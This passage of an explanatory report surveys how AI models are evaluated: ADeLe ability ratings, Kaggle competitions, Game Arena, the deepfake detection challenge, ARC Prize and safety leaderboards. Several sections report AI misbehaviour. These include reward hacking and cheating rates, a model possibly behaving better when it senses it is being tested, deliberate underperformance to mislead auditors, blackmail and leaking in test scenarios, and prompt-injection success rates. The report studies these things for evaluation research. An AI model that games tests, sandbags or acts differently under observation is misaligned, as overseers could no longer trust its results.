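A test can also become harder without requiring more of the ability it is supposed to measure. A model that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A benchmark that gives a mark only for all ten therefore looks harder, even though the additions are just as simple. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues rate the time a task needs separately from its quantitative demand. They also record how easily a model could guess the answer, since guessing on multiple-choice questions can make a model look more able than it is.

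However, testing several abilities at once is sometimes appropriate. Doctors need knowledge, logic and careful reading together, so a benchmark for medical assistants should probably combine them. This is a problem only if someone reads the result as a score for logic alone.

### How far to trust the ratings

ADeLe depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated 900 examples, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each one. They discussed large disagreements and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where scores above 0.7 usually count as good.

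GPT-4o's average of 0.86 is less precise than it sounds. By the usual formula for this index, two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score 0.83, so GPT-4o could be a level off quite often and still average 0.86. Being one level off is a big mistake if each level is ten times more selective than the last.

Such errors harm the forecasts less than they harm the explanations. A predictor can learn that a model often fails tasks GPT-4o rates 4, even if people would rate those tasks 3. But a developer who reads the profile as proof that the model lacks medical knowledge may fix the wrong thing. Some scales are also hard to tell apart in the data. The learning and abstraction scale, for example, has correlations above 0.8 with two others.

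GPT-4o may also have been easier to predict than other models because of how Zhou and colleagues cleaned the data. They removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two model judges, one of them GPT-4o, did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. This removed doubtful grades, but it also tailored the data to GPT-4o. The effect can't be very large, since Llama 3.1 405B had an AUROC of 0.87.

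### Newer models and longer tasks

The strongest model in the preprint, o1, dates from 2024, and the researchers ran it at a low reasoning setting. Microsoft's summary of the *Nature* paper also mentions GPT-5, but models from late 2026 are much stronger. If a new model solved 98% of the 16,108 questions, a predictor would have only about 320 failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales beyond 5 and adding harder questions, which would let them keep the existing ratings.

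Failures are harder to predict for agents. The researchers left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, and they concede that few of their questions involve interaction or changing plans. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Its later steps also depend on what it did earlier, so if it opens the wrong file, it faces a different task from the one somebody rated beforehand.

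ADeLe also measures what a model can do, which isn't always what it tends to do. For example, an agent that can ask for a customer's confirmation may not do so. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's co-authors hopes to extend the method to measure tendencies too, which could help test whether models behave as intended.

### From kinds of task to a single failure

A forecast can accurately predict how many tasks a model will fail without identifying which ones. If a well-calibrated predictor gives each of 1,000 tasks a 95% chance of success, the model will fail about 50, but those tasks have the same forecast as the rest.

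When the probabilities differ between tasks, users can check just the riskiest ones. How much work this saves depends on the AUROC. Suppose a model fails 150 of 1,000 tasks, and users want to catch 120 of those failures. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.88, users would also have to check about 175 tasks that the model got right. At 0.71, the figure for o1 on new benchmarks, they would have to check about 445 such tasks, bringing the total to more than half of the 1,000.

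ADeLe always gives the same forecast for two questions with the same ratings and the same chance of a lucky guess, so it would usually miss the difference when a model solves one version of an easy question but fails another that needs the same skill. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* asks each question in four versions because models can fail this way. A predictor that sees only the question also can't predict which of several identical runs will fail, and Eureka found that some models' results changed between runs on a good share of questions.

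The forecasts also count all failures equally, so a user who cares about harm would need a separate estimate of how serious each failure might be.

Predictions can still be useful despite these limits. Zhou and colleagues suggest sending a task to the model most likely to solve it, or refusing tasks on which failure is too likely. Both can reduce failures even if no one knows exactly which tasks would have failed.

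### Use outside the original study

Other researchers can test these claims because the ratings and scoring guides are public. On its *ADeLe v1.0* website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites people to apply the scales to new benchmarks and send in results for new models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings to train predictors that estimate risk before a model answers. This reuse suggests that the method is practical, but it is a weaker check than repeating the study with different raters and newer models.

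Microsoft suggests that ADeLe could become a standard framework for research, policymaking and security audits, but its two announcements name no product that uses it. The public scales could also help a dishonest developer mislead auditors. Zhou and colleagues warn that a developer could make a strong model fail the more demanding questions on purpose to produce a believable profile of a weaker one.

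## What do open competitions add?

Open competitions bring in testers and methods that a company doesn't have, and some show how a system performs on material its makers have never seen. But there is little public evidence that competitions have changed the models people use. In some, the public writes tests for models. In others, models play games against each other, or teams build their own systems, which are scored on a hidden test. Most of the recent competitions run on Kaggle, which Google owns.

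### When the public writes the tests

In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened a month-long hackathon for new tests of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) list ten mental abilities they expect such a system to need. Entrants wrote tests for the five that existing tests cover worst: learning, attention, metacognition, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning. Prizes totalled $200,000: $10,000 for each of the two best entries per ability and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

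An entry in this kind of contest is itself a test, so there is no automatic way to score it. Kang and Aaron (2026), who work on Kaggle's evaluation products, say in their talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* that AI is not very good at judging originality and that it is also hard to get human experts to agree. Entrants therefore have a reason to write tests that impress judges within a month, even if people may not want to run them a year later.

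Lothian, an entrant in the executive-functions track, describes a test of shift scheduling in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*. A program generates rosters with between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill. Standard optimisation software finds the best possible roster, and the test scores the model's roster against it from 0 to 100. Models averaged 81.5 on small rosters, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 came second overall with 71.4, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 63.1, but on large rosters Claude beat it by 47.6 to 31.2. A hospital manager could learn more from the scores by roster size than from the overall ranking, because they show roughly how big a roster can get before the model stops being useful.

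zxsimon, who won a prize in the same track with a partner, gives an account of their test in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. Turn Bench consists of simple games whose rules or goals can change partway through. In one, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm to produce them. Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time, described this as a critical mistake, and then kept building. An agent with that habit could waste a lot of a customer's money, so it's a useful failure to know about.

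But zxsimon thinks a good test should either closely resemble the real job or give stable results when the wording and context change, and he admits that Turn Bench does neither. Burnell and Kelly want each model compared with a representative sample of adults, but Turn Bench's creators tried their games on only five people. To save money, they also stop some games early and award a win once the model has switched to the right strategy. zxsimon reports that models that switch nearly always go on to win, but a test of reliability would need to count the ones that don't.

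Google DeepMind and Kaggle announced the winners on 1 June. One $25,000 prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Another went to an entry that users of the forum Hacker News called "blatant AI slop", meaning careless machine-written work, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article is weak evidence because it is an opinion piece based on a forum thread, and it doesn't name the entry, describe a fault in the test or include a reply from the judges. The test could be sound even if its description is badly written. Kang and Aaron promised that all the hackathon's results would be open source. If they are, critics could run the test to find out whether it is sound.

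Neither zxsimon nor nocode.tech gives the number of entries. There is no public sign yet that Google or any other company has adopted any of the winning tests for its own development.

Kaggle also lets anyone write a test without waiting for a contest. Aaron and Risdal (2026) explain in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* that users write tasks, group them into a benchmark and run it on models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, free up to a quota. Kaggle saves the exact outputs so others can check the results. Free access matters because a teacher or an engineer may not be able to pay several companies to use their models.

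Kang and Aaron's best example is a benchmark by a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience. He told them about severe incidents there in which people did not follow safety procedures and some died, and he wanted to know whether AI could help prevent more. His questions come from his own experience and appear nowhere else on the web. An AI company probably would not have written them, because few of its customers run wastewater plants.

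It is hard to get people to do this work. A company tests its own product because it wants to sell it, but an engineer who writes a good benchmark for everyone else gets little in return. Kaggle offers points and medals, and prizes have helped. DEV Community, a site for programmers, announced another $2,500 for five winners in *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge* (2026). The contest attached to *Humanity's First Exam* is also an attempt to pay outsiders for their ideas.

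### When models play each other

Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched Game Arena with chess in August 2025, and added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026. The opening event was a knockout between eight models. But according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the official ranking is based on every model playing every other more than a hundred times.

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of games and there are no draws. In a single game, the weaker model has a 40% chance of knocking out the stronger one. Over 100 games, its chance of winning more than half is about 2%. But if every pair of eight models plays 100 games, the competition takes 2,800 games, while a single-game knockout takes seven. Luck matters even more in poker, because a bad player with good cards can win a hand. Kang and Aaron report that they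 needed about 400,000 hands to get statistically significant results.

The games produce a rating for each model. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, the difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A model rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time. A test with fixed questions stops being useful once every good model scores close to 100%, but ratings have no maximum, so a stronger model can still get a higher one by beating the current leader.

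A rating only measures a model relative to its opponents, so if every model started to blunder twice as often, the ratings might not change. Google acknowledges that Stockfish, a specialised chess program, would beat all of these models, so even the leader is far from perfect play. Comparisons over time are also unreliable because old models are withdrawn and, Kang and Aaron complain, companies aren't always honest about which model is answering.

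Ratings are also a poor measure of consistency. Two models that each win 76% of their games would get the same rating, even if one plays steadily a little better than its opponent and the other plays brilliantly but gives away its queen in every fourth game. Kaggle publishes the records of the games, so researchers could tell the two models apart by using a program like Stockfish to count their serious mistakes.

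Google says that planning and adapting under pressure in a game is similar to the thinking that science and business require. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) describes the communication and negotiation in Werewolf as the same abilities that office assistants need. Neither gives data on whether models that win games make fewer mistakes at work. Stockfish plays chess better than any human but can't do other tasks. Chess may reveal more about a language model because it wasn't built to play chess, but that advantage shrinks if companies start training their models on the games.

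A model could do worse at poker and still be more reliable at a task such as managing savings, where most people would prefer caution. Kang and Aaron found that some newer models play poker worse because they are more averse to risk, while Grok tends to bet everything it has.

In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the "werewolf" team and lie about it, while the others try to identify them through discussion. Kelly presents the game as a safe place to study deception, since researchers can test how well a model detects manipulation and how well it manipulates others. These two abilities need separate scores, because a higher overall rating could mean that a model has become better at telling lies, when only an improvement at spotting them would be reassuring.

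In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Google owns Kaggle, and Google DeepMind helped to set up Game Arena, although Kelly calls the contest independent. The rules decide who wins each game, and the harness is public, so rigging a result would be hard. But the organisers choose the games and write the prompts, and either choice could unintentionally favour some models.

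### How the best deepfake detector failed on real videos

The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–20 shows most clearly what a hidden test can add. Facebook ran it on Kaggle with backing from Microsoft and Amazon. Teams had to build software that estimates the probability that a video is a deepfake. In this competition, that meant a neural network had swapped one person's face for another's.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), by the contest's organisers Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, describes the videos used. Facebook paid 3,426 people to appear in videos and swapped some of their faces by several methods. Teams received about 119,000 ten-second clips for training. While the contest was open, a leaderboard ranked their detectors on 4,000 other clips that they couldn't see. The final ranking used another 10,000, half of them new clips of Facebook's actors and half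 real videos from the internet. Entrants did not know how the organisers had built either test set, as one team confirms in *Video Face Manipulation Detection Through Ensemble of CNNs* (2020).

The organisers scored detectors by log loss, which is the average over all clips of:

−ln(probability the detector gave to the right answer)

A detector that is 90% sure and right loses 0.11 on that clip, and one that is 90% sure and wrong loses 2.30. A detector that answers "50%" every time scores 0.69. Lower is better. Of the 2,114 teams, Selim Seferbekov's came first:

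| Detector | Facebook's new clips | Internet videos | Whole hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov (1st) | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM (2nd) | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NTechLab (3rd) | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Always "50%" | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Seferbekov's loss on Facebook's clips equals that of a detector that always gives the right answer a probability of 82%. The equivalent figure is 52% on the internet videos and 65% over the whole hidden set. These percentages are not the shares of clips that the model classified correctly. *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* (2021) reports a loss of 0.192 for the "winning model" on the earlier public set, although this may be the leaderboard's top score at the time and not Seferbekov's.

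If 0.192 is about right, the winner did as well on Facebook's new clips as on the public set. Those clips showed people who were in no earlier set, and some had distractions new to the teams, such as a dog mask drawn over the face. So memorising actors or tuning to the leaderboard can't explain much of the fall in performance. Almost all of it happened on the internet videos, where other people had made the fakes with their own software and filmed the genuine clips in their own way. The detectors had learned to recognise Facebook's deepfakes, and this only partly helped them recognise deepfakes made by others.

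Of the top five teams, NTechLab had the lowest loss on Facebook's clips and the highest on the internet videos, where it did slightly worse than a detector that always answers "50%". A company that had tested only on its own material would have picked the detector that did worst of the five on internet videos.

Log loss makes the failure look somewhat more complete than it was. The best AUROC on the internet videos was 0.734, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The detectors could still separate real videos from fakes to some extent, but their predictions were overconfident. Dolhansky and colleagues take this partial success as evidence that training on their clips helps detect real deepfakes, but they concede that the problem remains unsolved.

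Whether that would be good enough depends on the job. When Seferbekov's detector was set strictly enough to catch only a tenth of the fakes among the internet videos, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. When it was set to catch nine tenths, only 54% of the videos it flagged were fake. If half of the internet videos were fakes, as in the test as a whole, the looser setting would also have flagged about 77% of the genuine ones. Even the strict setting would be awkward on a large website, because if one video in 1,000 were fake, the detector would flag about 20 genuine videos for each fake it caught. It might still help a journalist checking a single suspicious clip.

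### Do winning methods reach general models?

ARC Prize is an annual contest, run by an organisation of the same name, that uses small puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The 2025 contest used a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and set a target of 85% on a hidden set of puzzles, within strict limits on computing (ARC Prize, 2025). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best scored 24%.

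Two Nvidia researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won the contest. According to Nvidia, large reasoning models were too slow for the contest's limits, so the pair used larger models in advance to invent a big collection of puzzles, then trained a small model with about four billion parameters on them. During the test, the small model also trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering it. This approach cost about $0.20 a puzzle.

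Nvidia says that this system outperformed far larger and more expensive models, but that is true only within the contest's limits. In its analysis of the results, ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a general model that anyone could pay to use, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Another system had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its own solutions, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to about $30 a puzzle. Nvidia's team built a system that solved puzzles cheaply, which is what the contest rewarded, but a system trained on one kind of puzzle can't do other work, such as answering a customer's email.

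Its methods might still be useful elsewhere. ARC Prize expects general versions of the check-and-revise approach to eventually move "behind the API", meaning into the commercial models themselves, but it names no model that had already adopted a method from a winning entry. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell where a similar technique in a later product came from, because companies were already training models to check their own work and could have developed it themselves.

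There is better evidence that general models improve contest entries than that contests improve general models. The Nvidia team relied on general models to make its puzzles. In the 2026 contest, which uses interactive games instead of grids, one of the first prizes went to a Tufa Labs entry built around Qwen 3.6, a general model that people can run on their own computers. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better general models and to letting the model work with images, and that it found hand-made tools made the results worse.

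The puzzles themselves may have reached general models more directly, through their training data. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the usual ARC code for colours (3 for green, for example), although nobody had mentioned ARC or colours to it. The organisers conclude that its training data included a lot of ARC material, but can't say whether Google put it there on purpose. Training on it probably helped the model with the puzzles, but that's no reason to expect more reliable answers to other questions.

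### What companies can't easily do for themselves

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for competitions in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They all worked at Kaggle, which hosts competitions, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They argue that a published test quickly loses its value because models train on it, and that a contest avoids this by giving everyone a new task at the same time. Kaggle can also run entries on isolated computers, so it never has to share the questions.

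Some contests go further and prevent leaks by using answers that nobody knows when entries close. In one, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. In the Konwinski Prize, the organisers froze each entry for three months and then tested it on software faults reported in the meantime. A company could copy both methods, but it would have to wait months for results and may have replaced the model by then.

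Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. Most of Kaggle's own newer projects would fail that rule. Community Benchmarks sends every question to the servers of the company whose model it tests, and *Humanity's First Exam* does the same, even with its private prompts. Only a contest that runs entries offline passes, and few companies would hand over their best models for that. An open competition can therefore rarely both test the models most people use and keep its questions completely secret. This is less of a problem for Game Arena, since a game has no answer key.

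Testing models on equal terms is also difficult. Kang and Aaron recall that an AI company disliked its result on a benchmark Kaggle had published, so it reran the test and announced a much higher score. The company had turned on its own feature for condensing long conversations, while Kaggle had tested every model without one. Kaggle's method compares the models more fairly, but the company's customers can use the feature, so the higher score may better predict what they will experience.

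When a contest's host also competes, every choice it makes about the contest looks suspicious, even if it is reasonable. Facebook avoided this problem in its deepfake contest. Its researchers knew how they had made the fakes, so they published no detector of their own trained on the clips.

Competitions also concentrate a great deal of effort on whatever the organisers score. Sculley and colleagues observe that combining the best entries rarely improves much on the winner, so entrants seem to get nearly everything they can out of the data. This worked very well in the OpenVaccine contest, where entrants achieved a 25% improvement in four weeks in predicting how fast the RNA in vaccines breaks down. The organisers confirmed that the methods also worked on much longer molecules than those in the contest. The deepfake teams worked just as hard, but their training clips were a poor sample of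 what people post online.

Few contests target reliability directly. One that does is Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open from September to 30 November 2026. Teams write programs that predict whether an AI system answered a given question correctly. The organisers test the programs on unreleased answers and grade their predictions by Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. The ten best teams must publish their code.

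Work often stops once a competition's prize money is paid, and the publication rule helps with this too. Kang and Aaron describe a similar problem with academic benchmarks, whose creators move on to the next paper and let the leaderboard go stale. Repeating a contest also helps work continue. The Tufa Labs entry developed from the system that had won an earlier ARC contest. *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021) and Dolhansky and colleagues report that a smaller contest with 3,000 hidden videos followed the deepfake challenge, and that two of its three best teams used EfficientNet, the family of image-recognition models that Seferbekov had used.

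### Have contests changed any products?

There is no well-documented case of a company changing a product because of the results of one of these contests. Dolhansky and colleagues describe the clips they released and the methods of the five best teams, but don't mention any plan to use a winning detector on Facebook. The announcements of Game Arena and Community Benchmarks don't name any model that Google or anyone else improved using either one.

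The ARC Prize contest affected what AI companies worked on and measured, but it is unclear whether their customers got better models as a result. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their priorities to work on its puzzles, and that several large companies had told it about internal projects. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores in the documents that accompany new models. The organisers had a strong incentive to overstate their influence.

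Companies rarely explain why they changed a model, so some contests may have had effects that outsiders don't know about. But a sponsor that spent $200,000 on a hackathon would probably want to announce that the winning test had helped it fix something, and so far no sponsor has announced this.

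## Do safety leaderboards and attack contests make models safer?

Safety leaderboards and attack contests have exposed serious weaknesses in leading models, but the public evidence doesn't yet show that either has made later models safer. Most safety leaderboards test every model on the same fixed set of risky requests. In an attack contest, people invent their own ways to make a model misbehave and try another when one fails.

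### How AILuminate grades a model

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chat assistants from MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests for AI. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes the trial version. That version covered one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and three types of user: typical, malicious and vulnerable. MLCommons listed 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven, so a model could do well and still be dangerous in the other six.

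*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the trial version's makers found other faults that would have given people "a false sense of safety". More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the full version, AILuminate. They found many more faults and recorded them even when nobody had a fix.

AILuminate grades a model separately for each hazard, so good answers about one can't make up for bad answers about another. It also compares the model with reference systems. Suppose a reference system gives unsafe answers to 40 of 1,000 requests about self-harm, and a new model gives unsafe answers to 20. The new model's rate is half the reference rate, which is easier for a buyer to interpret than 2% alone. But at that rate, the model would still give 2,000 unsafe answers to 100,000 such requests. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference system that gave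 only 10 unsafe answers, the unchanged model would go from half the reference rate to twice the reference rate.

*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists contributors from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm, and from universities, NASA and the European Commission's AI Office. Companies are more likely to accept a test they helped to write. They also have an interest in leaving out hazards their own models handle badly, although no single company could easily control a group this large and varied.

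### What the Frontier Hazard Tracker found

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that they cover reward hacking, prompt injection, manipulative design and ideological bias, among other things. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives some further results. The rates below show how often a model cheated or how often an attack succeeded, so lower is better:

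| Test | Some of the lowest rates | Some of the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

The gaps between the best and worst models are far too wide to be chance, but the small gaps near the top mean little. The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the rest would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole difference between Astra and the two Claude models.

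Two of Google's models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, and a different one was among the worst for reward hacking. The contrast may partly reflect the difference between Google's flagship models and its cheaper Flash line. Still, a firm whose agent reads emails from strangers should look mainly at prompt injection, and one whose agent writes software unsupervised should worry more about reward hacking, so an average of the two rates would be of little use to either.

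The prompt-injection rates are for up to 15 attacks. If each batch of 15 had an independent 2.3% chance of success against Argon, an attacker would have about a 21% chance of succeeding within 150 attacks. The real figure could be lower, because many of the later attacks might fail for the same reason as the earlier ones, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An OpenAI model came first on reward hacking. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, yet one of its models did worst on prompt injection. This is a good reason for someone else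 to repeat the tests, though none of it shows that the results are biased.

Astra may also behave better in tests than elsewhere. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If it cheats less when it suspects it is being tested, its reward-hacking rate in ordinary work would be higher than 0.8%.

The tracker is too new to have had much effect on models. Kolter hopes it will start a "race to the top" on safety. That could happen if customers choose models by their safety scores, but companies would then compete to improve whatever the tests measure.

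### Do safety tests measure safety or ability?

A company can raise its scores on many safety tests just by making its models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' safety scores with a general capability score to find out which tests allow this. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They converted each test's results to a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make a combined score vary as much as possible between models:

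capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

A single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 sets of results, because a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the rank correlation. If no models tie, it is:

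rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. In their results, a higher safety score always means a safer model:

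| Safety test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Give answers people like | 79% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answer from the facts supplied, not a stereotype | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid a stereotype when the facts are missing | −37% |
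| Three jailbreak tests | Refuse harmful requests despite attempts to get around its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP | Lack knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

BBQ, a test of social bias, has two versions, and the small difference between them changes what the test measures. For example, a question might describe an older man and a younger man and ask which one struggles with computers. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the right response is that nobody can tell. In the clear version, the text supplies the answer, so a model can get it right just by reading well. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results from the clear version as evidence of safety.

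"Safetywashing" concludes that around half of the safety tests it examined mostly track capability, though the exact share depends on what counts as a safety test. The paper includes GPQA, a set of hard science questions, because researchers have used it to study how people might supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Most readers would call GPQA a test of ability, and leaving out such tests would lower the share.

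### Accuracy in disguise

The Brier score, which tests how well a model's confidence matches its results, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on one large test. This is because the score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which depends on accuracy even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to every answer, while another is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 (lower is better).

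The first model would get about 0.95 and the second 0.76 on Rabanser and colleagues' predictability score, which is based on the Brier score. That score can therefore rise just because a model makes fewer mistakes, even if users get no better warning of the remaining ones. Another measure, which compares only stated confidence with the actual success rate, had a correlation of just 20% with accuracy.

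### What the objection leaves standing

A safety score that tracks capability can still reflect a real benefit. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer, whether or not anyone at the company was working on safety. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they argue that a company shouldn't describe the gain as the result of safety work, and that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models bigger won't solve.

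Greater capability can make other risks worse. In the same study, the more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A company that reported only its TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores would seem to be making its models safer in every way, even as these risks grew.

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned random scores would have no correlation with capability either. A high correlation can exaggerate the effect of capability, because it ignores the size of the differences in safety scores. If scores rose only from 90.0% to 90.5% between the weakest and the strongest model, the correlation could still be 100%, but the gain would be too small to support a claim of much progress.

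With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true correlation between about −10% and 60%. The real uncertainty is greater because models from the same company tend to resemble each other. The very high and very low figures in the table are therefore more trustworthy than those near the 40% line.

### Newer models and conflicting rankings

Later studies of newer models found similar results, though none repeats the original study exactly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge.

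In R-Judge, one of the safety tests, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is safe or unsafe. When Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to correct judgements of safe and unsafe records, the scores had a 71% correlation with MMLU. When they counted only how many of the safe records a model judged correctly, the correlation was 16%. The same answers can therefore appear to measure ability or something quite different, depending on how they are scored.

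R-Judge's official score has a more basic flaw. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many unsafe records the model catches, and how many of its "unsafe" verdicts are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A company that used such a program to monitor its agents would get an alarm for everything the agents did.

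AgentHarm, another of the tests, is hard to interpret for a different reason. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes and doesn't score refusals separately, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main tests, perhaps partly because it was incompetent. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

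Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a false trade-off. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −64%, but among 18 models the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative, so claims about what makes models safe need to be tested on many more than seven models.

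More capable models still don't seem to do much better on tests of how they choose to behave. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak secrets, and the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44%. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Ren and colleagues had found in 2024 that knowledge of ethics rose with capability but good behaviour didn't.

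*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked whether safety tests agree with each other, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two tests of bias should rank the models in a similar order, and should agree more with each other than with a test of reasoning. The safety tests often failed this check. Rankings on tests of the same kind of safety were only weakly correlated, and some tests agreed more when they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a subject.

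Weak agreement between tests means that a single score can't stand for a model's "bias" or "safety" in general. It doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because one test of bias might be about job applications and another about insults, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. Two years after Ren and colleagues' warning, BBQ was often the only measure of bias that companies reported when they released a model.

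### Why fixed attacks can mislead

A fixed test is less reliable for security than for arithmetic, because attackers change their methods when a defence starts to work. A company might train its model to refuse every attack in a published set, or build a filter that recognises them. The model would then get a perfect score, but a new attack might still succeed.

Zou argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that, for this reason, fixed tests create a false sense of security. They are still useful because they are easy to repeat and test every model against the same attacks. A bad result is also informative, because a model that fails against known attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones.

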